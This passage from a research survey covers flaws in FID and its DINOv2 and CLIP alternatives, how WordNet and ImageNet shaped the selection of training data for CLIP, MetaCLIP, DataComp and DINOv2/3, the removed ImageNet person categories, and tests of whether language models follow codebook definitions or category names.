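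To explain this, Lee and Kim split FID into contributions from separate directions in feature space. One direction, running from cluttered scenes to simple ones with a single subject, accounted for 24.0% of the total and about two-thirds of the increase. It was also the largest contributor when they used DINOv2 features, so ImageNet's labels are probably not responsible for it. ImageNet's classes did help describe a smaller direction, which accounted for 2.5%. Lee and Kim could not identify it from a list of photographic concepts, but it roughly matched the last layer's weights for foods such as Dungeness crab, mashed potato and burrito. The classes may therefore matter less for everyday scenes than for portraits.

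Small differences in FID can also be due to chance. For *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained 25 copies of one generator that differed only in their random seeds, and the copies' average FIDs ranged from 33.75 to 35.42. They advise treating differences below about 1.3% as inconclusive.

### FID in 2026

Researchers have known about these problems for years and still report FID. Dufour and colleagues attribute this partly to a decade of comparable FID scores, which a new metric would lack. Even *MIND* (2026), which proposes a different distance, presents its results with Inception features so that readers can compare them with FID. *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images* (2026) uses FID as its only numerical measure, but it does give reference values, such as the FID between healthy scans and real diseased ones.

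Many papers now report a second distance alongside FID, usually the same formula computed on DINOv2 features, as in *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026). *CorrFlow* (2026) adds ConvNeXt and CLIP features. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) uses DINOv2 as its main feature space and reports FID as a secondary metric.

The preference for DINOv2 comes largely from a 2023 paper by Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. They had more than 1,000 people judge whether images were real or came from one of 41 generators. Diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the four datasets, but GANs often had better FIDs. With DINOv2 features, the distance agreed much better with people's judgements.

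They also repeated the heatmap test. On portraits, the regions important to Inception were again mostly outside the face. A newer classifier trained on ImageNet-21k had similar faults, so a longer list of classes is evidently not enough to fix the problem. Part of the cause may be that training a network to give each picture a single label rewards it for concentrating on one object.

The choice of features can change which generator appears better. Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, scored many recent ImageNet generators both ways. These five show some of the sharpest disagreements:

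| Generator | FID | Distance on DINOv2 features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| StyleGAN-XL | 2.09 | 318.00 |
| DiT-XL/2 (250 steps) | 1.92 | 108.55 |
| iMF-XL/2 | 1.48 | 138.65 |
| Drifting-L | 1.24 | 213.14 |
| RAR-XL | 1.19 | 263.36 |

FID improves with every row of the table, while the DINOv2 distance gets steadily worse from the second row on. Vashist and colleagues consider DINOv2 only a partial solution, because the formula still reduces each set of images to averages and covariances, whichever features it uses. They draw two visibly different pentagons of points with the same average and covariance, so the Fréchet distance between them is zero.

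### What the replacement features inherit

DINOv2 learned without labels, but ImageNet influenced which images it learned from. According to *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026), its developers started from curated "seed" images, including some from ImageNet-21k, and searched about 1.2 billion web images for similar ones to build a training set of 142 million. A distance based on DINOv2 therefore uses features that were not trained to predict the 1,000 classes, though WordNet's nouns still have some indirect influence on them through the seeds. In *DINOv2* (2023), training on this wider set gave better results than training on ImageNet-21k on every benchmark except ImageNet-1k.

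The metric CMMD uses CLIP features, which have a similar indirect link because some of the search terms used to collect CLIP's training images came from WordNet. In tests by Stein and colleagues, CLIP's heatmaps concentrated on a few main objects or facial features, perhaps because captions seldom describe texture or fine detail.

A replacement metric can also have the same problem as the ImageNet critic. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) tests a method for improving generators, including SeFi-Image, which works in a space built on DINOv2 features. On COCO, the method gave SeFi-Image its best DINOv2 distance, but two alternatives had better CMMD scores (0.559 and 0.579, against 0.602). The paper treats CMMD as the more independent measure here.

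In specialised fields, researchers sometimes replace ImageNet's taxonomy with one closer to their subject. *The limits of reconstruction fidelity and evaluation in medical image synthesis* (2026) compared ImageNet features with those of a network pretrained on RadImageNet, a labelled collection of medical scans. On chest X-rays, the same formula could give a different generator the best score depending on which features it used. For radar images, *Consistency-Regularized GAN for Few-Shot SAR Target Recognition* (2026) does not rely on FID, because Inception was trained on photographs of everyday things. Instead, it measures how much a classifier improves when the generated images are added to its training data.

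## Tracing WordNet through training data and published models

WordNet and ImageNet influenced CLIP and DINOv2 through the training images their developers chose, not through class labels. Papers, dataset documents and model files record many of these choices, so researchers can trace WordNet from one project to another. These records can show that a developer used a list at a particular step, but measuring the list's effect requires training another model without it, which few people have done.

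### CLIP's search terms

OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data or its list of search terms, but Radford and colleagues describe the list in a footnote. They started with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, then added pairs of words that often occur together, the titles of popular Wikipedia articles, and every WordNet synset not already on the list, for a total of 500,000 terms. They searched for images whose accompanying text contained one of these terms, took up to 20,000 images per term, and ended with 400 million. They do not say how many of the terms came from WordNet.

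The best estimate comes from *Demystifying CLIP Data* (Xu, Xie et al., 2023), which rebuilt the list for MetaCLIP, an open reconstruction of CLIP's data selection.

| Source of the entries | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WordNet synsets | 86,654 | 17.3% |
| Single words from Wikipedia | 251,465 | 50.3% |
| Word pairs from Wikipedia | 100,646 | 20.1% |
| Wikipedia article titles | 61,235 | 12.2% |

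OpenAI's figure may differ, because Xu and colleagues had to estimate the cut-offs for word pairs and titles. The 17.3% is also a poor measure of WordNet's influence. Common nouns such as "dog" are in both WordNet and Wikipedia, so the split depends partly on which source they are counted under. In addition, 114,000 of the 500,000 entries matched no caption in the web data that Xu and colleagues searched.

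MetaCLIP matches entries to captions as plain text. A caption with the word "crane" matches the entry "crane" whether the picture shows the bird or the machine. The matching doesn't use WordNet's definitions or hierarchy, so at this step WordNet contributes only a vocabulary, not a full label taxonomy.

### How the balancing works

Captions on the web use some words far more than others. In a pool of 1.6 billion image-text pairs, "photo" had 54 million matches, and about 16,000 entries (3.2% of the list) accounted for 94.5% of all matches. To even this out, MetaCLIP gives an entry e with nₑ matches the probability

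pₑ = min(1, t/nₑ)

where t is 20,000, as in CLIP. The program makes one random draw for each entry in a caption and keeps the pair if any draw succeeds, so

P(keep) = 1 − Π (1 − pₑ)

where the product runs over all the entries in the caption. Suppose a caption matches only "photo" and "Tokyo", which has 713,000 matches. The two probabilities are 0.0004 and 0.028, and the pair has about a 2.8% chance of staying in. If the caption also contains "bandages", which has 12,000 matches, the program always keeps it. (*The Benefits of Balance* (2024) shows that this kind of resampling amounts to one round of a statistical procedure that adjusts a table until its totals match chosen targets.)

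WordNet's influence is therefore likely to be greatest for rare nouns. If an uncommon noun is on the list, every caption that contains it enters the training data, but if it isn't, most of those captions enter only if another part of their text matches the list.

### Does the choice of list matter?

Xu and colleagues tested the selection method with a small vision transformer and scored it on ImageNet-1k by comparing each image with the class names as text. The model reached 57.4% accuracy when trained on 400 million pairs of images and English captions chosen without the list. Matching captions to the list raised accuracy to 60.8%, and balancing the matched pairs raised it to 65.5%. Training on all 1.6 billion matched pairs without balancing gave only 61.9%, despite using four times as much data.

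These runs show that the list and the balancing help, but they don't test WordNet's part of the list separately. Xu and colleagues also tried a list of the 500,000 most frequent terms in the captions. They report that it did worse, which they blame partly on misspellings and poor writing, but they give no figures. *Enhancing Vision-Language Model Pre-training with Image-text Pair Pruning Based on Word Frequency* (2024) reports a small experiment in which word frequency worked slightly better than MetaCLIP's list. Each method selected half of a collection of about three million captioned images, and the scores on ImageNet were 13.4% for word frequency and 12.9% for MetaCLIP's list. In a collection that small, many rare WordNet nouns would have few matches or none, so the result may not hold for billions of images. Neither experiment removes WordNet's entries while keeping Wikipedia's.

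A model can recognise a class even if the class name is not on MetaCLIP's list. A larger MetaCLIP model reached 84.7% accuracy on Stanford Cars, although the list contains none of that dataset's 196 class names. Those names combine make, model and year, and the list may well contain the separate words. For ImageNet-1k, the list contains 703 of the 998 distinct names. Xu and colleagues see a rough correlation across datasets between the number of names on the list and accuracy, but the datasets differ in many other ways.

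Models trained on datasets with very different vocabularies can have very different strengths. *Using Knowledge Graphs to harvest datasets for efficient CLIP model training* (2025) describes a dataset of 32.7 million images collected with the help of knowledge graphs, which are databases of things and their relations. A model trained on it scored 68.5% on ImageNet's 410 classes of living things and 57.9% on the other 590. OpenAI's CLIP of the same design, trained on 400 million images, scored 65.5% and 63.1%. The two datasets also differ in where their images and captions came from, so vocabulary may explain only part of the difference in scores.

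Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) extended the method beyond English in *MetaCLIP 2*. They used WordNets in 31 languages and Wikipedia text in 329, and kept a separate list for each language because the same string can mean different things in different languages ("mit" is German for "with"). They also chose a separate threshold t for each language so that entries below it supply about 6% of the matches, as in English.

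In a test with a small model, one merged list for all languages gave 62.1% accuracy on ImageNet. Separate lists for each language gave 61.1% with the English threshold and 64.7% with separate thresholds. A model trained only on English reached 67.5%. The way developers apply a list can change accuracy by several points even when its entries come from the same sources. Many WordNets in other languages began as translations of Princeton's synsets, so categories created for English may now affect which Indonesian-captioned images a model learns from, for example, though nobody seems to have measured this.

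### ImageNet photographs as reference points

Some developers select images by their resemblance to ImageNet. In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) built a pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from the web and compared ways of filtering it. For their image filter, they took English pairs with captions above a minimum length, used CLIP features to sort the images into 100,000 clusters, and kept only the clusters that were the nearest to at least one ImageNet training photograph. A separate text filter kept English captions that contained words from ImageNet's synsets.

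The table gives results for a pool of 1.28 billion pairs. Every model was trained on the same number of examples, with repeats where the filtered set was smaller. "Basic" means a filter for English, caption length and image size.

| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet accuracy | Image-text retrieval | Average over 38 tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.28 billion | 45.9% | 0.419 | 0.437 |
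| Basic | 298 million | 51.6% | 0.480 | 0.458 |
| Words from ImageNet synsets | 317 million | 56.1% | 0.352 | 0.466 |
| Images near ImageNet photographs | 293 million | 57.2% | 0.479 | 0.476 |

The basic filter and the image filter keep almost the same number of pairs, so they can be compared fairly. The image filter, which chooses images near ImageNet's, raised ImageNet accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. The average over all the tests rose by only 1.8 points, and retrieval (matching images with their captions) did not improve, so the filter mainly helped with ImageNet's own task. Retrieval fell sharply with the text filter, but not in runs with smaller pools, so the fall may be specific to this run.

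The published dataset, DataComp-1B, combines the image filter with a second filter that keeps the 30% of pairs whose image and caption match best according to OpenAI's CLIP. Using both filters instead of only the second raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.4% to 79.2% and the average from 0.650 to 0.663.

The image filter uses the ImageNet photographs without their labels. WordNet influenced which photographs were available as references, but the measured effect comes from sample selection and is not evidence that the new model sorts things into WordNet's categories. WordNet's influence through the CLIP filter is even less direct, because that filter selects data using a model whose own data came partly from WordNet search terms. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) found that this filter discards data related to LGBTQ+ people, older women and non-Western countries at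 higher rates, but did not examine whether WordNet or any other list was the cause.

### How DINOv2 and DINOv3 chose their images

Meta's researchers used ImageNet to choose most of the training images for DINOv2, even though they trained the model without labels. They included all of ImageNet-21k, about 14 million photographs, and added the four most similar web images for each of these photographs and the 32 most similar for each ImageNet-1k training photograph. Together, these make up about 112 million of the 142 million images, or 79%. The researchers measured similarity with a network trained on ImageNet-21k, also without labels.

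The DINOv2 paper also compares the selected images with an equal number of random images from the same web pool. Accuracy on ImageNet-1k was 85.8% with the selected images and 83.3% with the random ones. The selected images also did better on most other benchmarks, but the random ones did slightly better on ADE20K, which tests how well a model outlines the things in a scene. The other reference datasets included landmarks and several fine-grained collections, so these differences can't be attributed to ImageNet alone.

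For DINOv3 (2025), Siméoni and colleagues started from about 17 billion images posted publicly on Instagram. For one part of the training set, they clustered these images and sampled evenly from the clusters, which requires no reference images. For a second part, they selected images similar to those in existing datasets, as for DINOv2. They also added public datasets, including ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-21k. About a tenth of the training batches contained only ImageNet-1k images.

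They also trained a separate model on each of the first two parts. When they classified ImageNet-1k images by their nearest neighbours, the model trained on similar images scored 84.0% and the one trained on clustered images scored 79.4%. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and places, the model trained on clustered images did better, scoring 72.3% against 70.7%. This fits the DataComp result that reference images help most on tests that resemble them.

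A word list can also influence a model trained without text. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) trained models without labels or captions on images selected using MetaCLIP's word list, which includes nouns from WordNet.

### The person categories

ImageNet-21k had 2,832 categories of people because its builders took its categories from WordNet's nouns, which, as in any large dictionary, include insults and words for character. In September 2019, the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen criticised these categories in an essay, *Excavating AI*. Their website, ImageNet Roulette, let visitors upload a portrait and see how a model trained on the person categories classified it. The model labelled some visitors with racial slurs. Other categories, such as "kleptomaniac" and "loser", describe things that no photograph of a face can show, so applying them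 to a portrait makes an unsupported claim about the person.

ImageNet's own team was already reviewing the categories, and Kaiyu Yang, Klint Qinami and colleagues published the review in 2020 as *Towards Fairer Datasets*. They marked 1,593 of the 2,832 categories as unsafe, either because the word is offensive in itself or because applying it to a stranger might be, as with religion or sexual orientation. They then asked online workers to rate how easily each of the remaining 1,239 categories brings an image to mind, and only 158 scored at least 4 out of 5. The team attributed the problems partly to WordNet's dated vocabulary and partly to the plan to illustrate every noun, including those a picture couldn't show.

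The 2021 release of the full ImageNet dataset has 19,167 classes, 2,674 fewer than before, and omits most of the person branch. ImageNet-1k kept its classes for scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

### Output lists in published models

Changing a dataset does not change the models already trained on it or the older copies other people have saved. The number of outputs usually shows which version a model was trained on. A last layer with 21,841 outputs, or 21,843 for Google's copy, which has two extra entries, follows the old list. A model trained on the 2021 release would have 19,167.

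By this test the old list is still in use, although not every model trained on it can output its categories. The Hugging Face model card for Google's first ImageNet-21k vision transformer, *vit-base-patch16-224-in21k*, lists 21,843 classes but notes that Google's researchers set the last layer's weights to zero, so the model cannot assign any class until someone trains a new layer. Google's later "AugReg" vision transformers came with a working last layer for all 21,843 classes. In 2022, a year after the person categories were removed from the official dataset, Meta released versions of its ConvNeXt classifier with 21,841 outputs. Models like these can still return a withdrawn category when run with their original last layer.

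The list also circulates separately from the weights. Google released BiT, an earlier family of image models, with a file of the WordNet identifiers for the 21,843 outputs. In 2023, Gadre and colleagues took the ImageNet-21k synsets from BiT's files for a text filter that selected captions.

Model files show only what a network can output. The features of Google's first model may still separate the person categories, even though its last layer has no outputs for them.

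### Extracting a hierarchy from a model

Several groups have looked for a hierarchy inside the features and compared it with one made by people. Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, did this for 13 models that handle both images and text, nine of them versions of CLIP. They averaged the features of each class, then repeatedly merged the two most similar classes or groups until a single tree contained all the classes. They named each group after the WordNet entry whose text features were closest.

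The method takes names only from WordNet, so the trees may look more like WordNet than they are. One tree, built from the image features of a model called SigLIP, grouped birds and deer under "avifaunal", a word for the birds of a region.

For the comparison itself, Schwalbe and colleagues used three other hierarchies of general concepts, SUMO, OpenCyc and Yago. They matched each group in the tree to the most specific concept that covers all its members. If a group and a subgroup below it are δ steps apart in the reference hierarchy, the link between them scores

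S = min(1, 2/δ)

and a link with no path scores 0. Suppose a model groups horses with trucks. Only a very general concept, such as "physical object", covers both. If that is eight steps above "horse", the link scores 0.25, while a link of one or two steps would score 1. The score for the whole tree is the average over its links.

Trees from text features agreed with the human hierarchies better than trees from image features. The difference was real but very small, averaging 0.015 with a standard deviation of 0.032. Image features were much better for recognising pictures, with an average accuracy of 74% against 52% for text features. Across models, higher accuracy went with lower agreement, which suggests that good recognition doesn't depend on a human-like hierarchy.

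The larger trees also describe the models poorly. Schwalbe and colleagues classified images by starting at the top of the tree and choosing the closer branch at each step. This method was right 82% of the time on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, compared with 86.6% for choosing a class directly. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it was right 18% of the time, compared with 67.5%. Whether a tree of a thousand classes matches a human hierarchy may therefore reveal little about how the model works.

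### Why a similar tree is weak evidence

A model may group similar-looking things much as WordNet does without having learned from WordNet's labels. In 2010, Deng, Berg and colleagues trained classifiers for more than 10,000 ImageNet categories on hand-designed image features. The classifiers confused two categories more often when those categories were close together in WordNet. The labels could not have shaped the features, so this part of the resemblance must come from the images.

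Language is another common source. Dogs are described as animals and trucks as vehicles in captions and web pages, and a text encoder can learn these relationships without a list. In the study by Schwalbe and colleagues, text features had a small advantage, as one would expect if the trees came from ordinary English. The study's reference hierarchies are not independent of WordNet either, since Yago takes much of its structure from WordNet.

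More useful evidence would come from groupings that neither appearance nor common usage would suggest. WordNet, for example, classes both bassoons and screws as devices. If a model placed a bassoon closer to a screw than to an orchestra, appearance or usage would be a less likely explanation. One such case could still be chance, so a test would need many, chosen before anyone looked at the model.

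A controlled experiment would be better still. MetaCLIP's code is public, so a researcher could remove the entries that only WordNet contributed to the list, select the same number of image-text pairs from the same pool, and train again. Because any shorter list might lower accuracy, the researcher should also train a second model without an equal number of Wikipedia entries with similar match counts. If only the first model got worse at naming the missing things, or if its tree changed in a way that the second model's did not, WordNet's entries would be the likely cause. Xu and colleagues trained their smallest model in four days on 64 GPUs. Its ImageNet accuracy varied by only about 0.1 points between runs, so even a modest effect should be measurable.

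There is some reason to expect a modest effect. In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained models on the same ImageNet photographs with either class labels or captions. A class's accuracy depended less on its number of examples when the model learned from captions, and more descriptive captions weakened the link further. A search list changes how many examples of each thing are in the training data, and CLIP-style training seems to compensate for part of that. It can't compensate for things missing from the data altogether, so a difference is again most likely to appear with rare nouns.

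## Tests that set a written definition against a language model's own concept

A researcher can give a language model a new taxonomy without further training if the prompt includes the codebook. But the model may still go by the ordinary meanings of the category names instead of the codebook's definitions. For most documents, both lead to the same label, so the label does not show which the model used. For example, a street fight between two large crowds is a riot both in everyday English and under the codebook on political violence in Pakistan, so a model can label it correctly without using the definition.

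Experimenters therefore look for cases where the name and the definition disagree, or create them. The mob that beat up police officers is one such case. An answer of "riot" suggests the everyday meaning, and "violent political demonstration" suggests the codebook. Over a set of such cases, one can calculate

definition adherence = answers that follow the supplied definition / all answers

Low adherence to the definition does not prove that a model followed the label's name. Suppose that, on 100 documents where the definition and the name imply different answers, the model follows the definition 20 times, follows the name 50 times and gives another answer 30 times. Adherence is 20%, but only the 50 answers that follow the name are evidence of a competing concept, because the other 30 may be mistakes.

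The idea goes back to experiments with flipped labels. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google gave models prompts containing examples with reversed labels, such as positive film reviews labelled "negative". Small models kept using the words in their ordinary sense, while the largest often followed the reversed labels. Instruction tuning made models more likely to keep the ordinary sense. These prompts conveyed the new meaning only through examples, whereas newer tests state it in a written definition.

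### A rule about elephants

Halterman and Keith designed seven tests and ran them on small open models, with 7 to 12 billion weights, using the 12-category Pakistan codebook. The first four tests, which need no hand-labeled documents, check whether a model answers only with labels from the codebook, can name a category when given its definition word for word, can label the codebook's own examples, and gives the same answers when the categories appear in a different order.

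Three of the four models did well on everything except the order of the categories, which affected all of them. Halterman and Keith dropped the fourth, OLMo-7B, because it did so poorly. The three remaining models can evidently find a definition in a long prompt and match it to its label, so if they fail the harder tests, the reason is not simply that they can't locate the text.

The fifth test adds an arbitrary exclusion rule. Halterman and Keith insert a note into the codebook that a category "does not apply if the document discusses an elephant", and they add "And we also support elephants" to the document. They try all four combinations of the codebook with and without the note and the document with and without the added sentence.

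| Codebook | Document | Correct response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Original | Give the usual label |
| Original | Mentions elephants | Give the usual label |
| Has the elephant rule | Original | Give the usual label |
| Has the elephant rule | Mentions elephants | Reject the usual label |

Elephants have nothing to do with riots or assassinations, so a model could not have learned this rule from ordinary English or an earlier annotation project and must get it from the prompt. A model that ignores the rule still gets three of the four combinations right, so Halterman and Keith count a success only when all four are correct. The two models they tested, Mistral-7B and Llama-8B, did poorly.

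This is good evidence that the models did not reliably apply the codebook's exclusions. It is weaker evidence that their own concept was the cause, because a model could also miss one sentence in a codebook of about 2,000 tokens (word pieces).

Halterman and Keith's last two tests are more direct. One replaces the category names with meaningless ones such as "LABEL_1" and keeps the definitions. The other shuffles the real names, so that each stands above another category's definition. Both changes lowered the models' scores, so the names had been contributing something that the definitions did not.

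In one comparison, Mistral-7B also did better with the category names alone, scoring a weighted F1 of 0.29, than with the names and one-sentence definitions, where it scored 0.20. Weighted F1 is like macro-F1, except that common categories count for more. With the complete codebook, including clarifications and examples, the model scored 0.53. The comparison covered one model and one dataset, and Halterman and Keith are cautious about generalising from it.

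### Mistakes that break a written rule

Halterman and Keith also read a sample of Mistral-7B's answers by hand. One passage, from a South African party's manifesto, promised more financial support for university students from poor families. The model answered "welfare positive" and added that "education positive" might also fit, although the codebook explicitly excludes education from the welfare category.

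Another document described a Taliban attack on an army post. The model chose "attack on state", which sounds right, but the codebook reserves that label for attacks by another country's armed forces. The model's explanation included the fact that the attackers were not a state, but the model did not apply the rule to that fact. The explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

A written definition can also be broader than the everyday meaning of the word. The codebook's examples of riots include an attack by rivals in a land dispute that killed one man and injured his brother. Few English speakers would call that a riot, which may partly explain why Mistral-7B found only 33% of the events that human coders had marked as riots. When it did answer "riot", it was right 83% of the time.

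Some of the apparent mistakes were made by the human coders. Halterman and Keith disagreed with the official label for 4% of the sampled documents about Pakistan, 10% of those about American protests and 8% of the manifesto passages.

### What supervised tuning leaves undecided

Training on examples helped far more than changing the prompt. Halterman and Keith fine-tuned the models with a memory-saving form of LoRA on almost 21,000 labeled documents about Pakistan. Mistral-7B's weighted F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.82, and Llama-8B's from 0.57 to 0.81. Mistral-7B's score rose less on the American protests, from 0.65 to 0.72. On the manifestos, which are labeled with 142 categories, it rose from 0.15 to 0.38.

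The model may have made these gains by learning to follow definitions more closely, or by learning directly which kinds of story go with which label. It could do well the second way without using the codebook, because every training example for a dataset contained the same one.

A supplementary experiment by Halterman and Keith favours the second explanation. Tuned models did poorly on a codebook that was not in their training data, even after training on several others. The tuning had not made Mistral-7B any better at following codebooks in general. Halterman and Keith interpret this as overfitting and suggest that training on many more codebooks might work.

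If they are right, tuning replaced one built-in concept with another. A model that has learned the Pakistan project's sense of "riot" might also apply it in the next project, and it would then have inherited a label taxonomy in the full sense. Halterman and Keith do not break down the errors in a way that shows this. Repeating the elephant and swapped-name tests on the tuned model would help show what it learned.

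### Political events under new names

He and colleagues applied similar tests to a harder task, in which models classify what one marked party in a news report did to another. The 15 categories come from PLOVER, a coding scheme based on an older one called CAMEO, and the correct category often depends on whether the action has happened yet. When an activist announces a hunger strike against the security forces, the label is "threaten". The label changes to "protest" when the activist carries out the strike, and to "yield" when the activist ends it after negotiations.

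Short definitions raised the four models' average macro-F1 from 0.457 with label names alone to 0.574, and adding examples and rules for difficult cases raised it to 0.633. The definitions only slightly improved the models' ability to tell cooperation from conflict (0.893 to 0.914), but they helped much more with the finer task of also separating words from deeds (0.597 to 0.808).

He and colleagues then reversed the order of the entries in the richest codebook without changing the definitions. On a subset of 312 examples, 21.2% of the answers changed, but accuracy only rose from 0.619 to 0.625 because almost as many answers became wrong as became right.

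This instability is a problem for anyone using the labels as data, but it is not a sign that the models preferred their own concepts. A model that went entirely by the everyday meaning of the names would also give the same answers in any order. Sensitivity to order is a separate weakness.

Changing the names is more informative. The figures below are averages over the four models. The first column is accuracy and the other two are weighted F1, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

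| What the prompt contained | Original names | Meaningless names | Swapped names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short definitions | 0.612 | 0.566 | 0.105 |
| Definitions, examples and rules | 0.619 | 0.519 | 0.081 |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.152 |
| Only the relevant passages of the codebook | 0.633 | 0.522 | 0.191 |
| Labeled examples without definitions | 0.454 | 0.152 | 0.064 |

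When the label names were meaningless, models given definitions kept most of their performance, while models given only examples lost most of theirs, so the definitions must have helped. When the names were swapped, the same definitions were almost useless. In one case, the codebook paired the name "aid" with the definition of a threat, so a report that North Korea had threatened to shell a Christmas tree should have been labeled "aid", but the model answered "threaten". These models seem to use a definition when the name is meaningless, but mostly go by the name when the two conflict.

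A second dataset, which has only two labels, cooperation and conflict, supports this. Every method scored low on it too after the label names were swapped. Because a model had no third answer to give, the low scores mean that most answers kept the labels' original meanings.

The prompts had a flaw, however, which He and colleagues acknowledge. They renamed the entries but left some of the old names in the instructions and inside other definitions. Under one instruction, a protest to request something still counted as "protest". The swapped prompts therefore contradicted themselves, and a model could have taken the old meaning from them. He and colleagues also did not give the altered codebooks to human coders, who would probably make more mistakes with them too.

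An earlier system did much better than any of the four models, with a macro-F1 of 0.824. It compares each report with hand-written statements based on the codebook, then uses a fixed decision tree to determine whether the action was past, promised or halted. The rules about timing are therefore part of the program and do not depend on a model to apply them.

### Measuring how well a concept fits

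Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tried to measure a model's own concept of toxic language before giving the model any definition. Projects define toxic language very differently. One Twitter dataset counts only hatred or insults aimed at a group because of a trait such as race or religion, and excludes ordinary profanity. The Jigsaw dataset of online comments counts anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion.

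They asked nine models to describe each concept in their own words. A separate program, called a sentence encoder, turned the description and the dataset's official definition into lists of numbers, a and d, and they calculated

fit = (a · d) / (‖a‖ ‖d‖)

The measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The researchers averaged the result over six encoders to avoid depending on one. Nine models and six datasets gave 54 model-dataset pairs, each with a fit and an accuracy.

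Some datasets are easier than others, so a simple correlation between fit and accuracy would be misleading. Six of the models had an average fit of 0.784 and an accuracy of 90.2% on a collection of gaming chat, but 0.458 and 70.5% on Jigsaw. Differences like these produce a strong overall correlation (0.74) even if fit is unrelated to which model does best on a given dataset. Casanova and colleagues therefore removed the differences between datasets and correlated what remained. This partial correlation was 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.62), so fit accounts for about 17% of the remaining variation in accuracy.

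They also checked whether the models might have memorised the datasets, by giving each model the first 40% of a text and measuring how closely its continuation matched the original. By three measures, the models that reproduced more text were no more accurate once the differences between datasets were removed, so accuracy seems to depend more on knowing the concept than on having seen the examples.

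A correlation of 0.41 is moderate, and it may arise because better models both write better descriptions and classify better, without one causing the other. The correlation was higher, at 0.53, when the prompt already contained the official definition and four examples, although a model's own concept should presumably matter less once it has the right definition. The higher figure could mean that the old concept persists, but it could also occur if description quality and classification performance both reflected general ability. Casanova and colleagues note that only an experiment that changed the fit and nothing else could show cause.

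### Errors that better prompts do not correct

Casanova and colleagues then looked at the texts that a model got wrong when the prompt contained only the concept's name. When they added definitions or examples, the models corrected 34.8% of these errors. High-confidence errors were the most persistent. The models corrected 20.8% of errors for which they had reported more than 90% confidence, compared with 51.8% of those for which they had reported 60% to 70%.

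The 34.8% figure combines results from prompts with the correct definition and prompts in which Casanova and colleagues deliberately used another dataset's definition, so it is not a clean measure of what better prompts achieve. It also depends on the dataset's labels being correct. The models were initially marked wrong on about 20% of the texts. If 5% of all the labels were mistaken and a model judged those texts correctly, they would make up a quarter of its supposed errors, and a better prompt should not change its answers on them.

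In a smaller experiment that avoids the first problem, six models received three chances to correct an error. They first saw labeled examples, then the correct definition, and finally a request to reconsider. They had corrected 7.5% of the errors after the first step and 18.7% after the third. But the prompts also showed each model its previous answers, which may have encouraged it to stick to them.

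On average, adding the correct definition raised accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%. Larger models were not consistently easier to correct. Mistral-Small, with 24 billion weights, corrected 44.2% of its errors, while Llama-3.1, with 70 billion, corrected 31.3%. But Mistral-Small also changed 21.0% of its correct answers on other datasets to wrong ones when given the narrow Twitter definition.

### Wrong definitions do change answers

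In experiments by Casanova and colleagues, the definition given to a model clearly changed its answers, so a wrong definition can do harm. The researchers compared the share of texts that the models flagged with the share that people had labeled toxic, hateful or offensive. The models' share was 12.1 percentage points too low under the Twitter definition and 13.1 points too high under a broad definition written for online games. If 300 of 1,000 comments were toxic, the models would flag about 180 under the first definition and about 430 under the second.

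Accuracy on comments from the Fox News website also varied, from 61.6% with the gaming definition to 78.4% with the Twitter definition. The models were stricter when given a narrow definition and more lenient when given a broad one, as would be expected if they use the definition.

It is harder to tell how completely the models followed the new definition. The definitions of toxicity overlap, and nobody marked which comments would change category from one definition to the next. A model could apply a new definition perfectly and still give the same answer for most comments. Tests that swap label names avoid this problem because the correct answer changes for every document.

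The models' reported confidence hardly changed under a mismatched definition. It averaged 87.0% with no definition, 88.1% with the right one and between 85.0% and 90.6% with the wrong ones. Casanova and colleagues call this a failure of calibration, but note that the scores may reflect confidence given the instructions. A careful human coder with the wrong codebook might be just as confident. Researchers therefore can't rely on confidence scores to detect an unsuitable definition.

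Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, tested swapped definitions more systematically. Three labels can be paired with three definitions in six ways, one correct and five incorrect, and they tried all six. They scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Each cell below gives the score for the correct pairing, then the average score for the incorrect ones.

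| Model | Logical relations between sentences | Mental health posts | Hate speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.83 → 0.74 | 0.35 → 0.17 | 0.42 → 0.27 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 0.42 → 0.34 | 0.20 → 0.15 | 0.21 → 0.17 |
| Phi-3 | 0.24 → 0.23 | 0.32 → 0.11 | 0.20 → 0.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.51 → 0.48 | 0.10 → 0.07 | 0.05 → 0.05 |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that models generally give priority to the explicit definition. The numbers don't support this well if, as their description suggests, they scored the answers against the original labels. Take the first column, where the labels are "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction". In three of the five wrong pairings, two definitions change places and the third stays where it was. A model that followed the definitions perfectly would then match a third of the original labels, which is a score of 0. In the other two pairings all three definitions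 move, and it would match none, for a score of −0.5. Its average would be

(3 × 0 + 2 × (−0.5)) / 5 = −0.2

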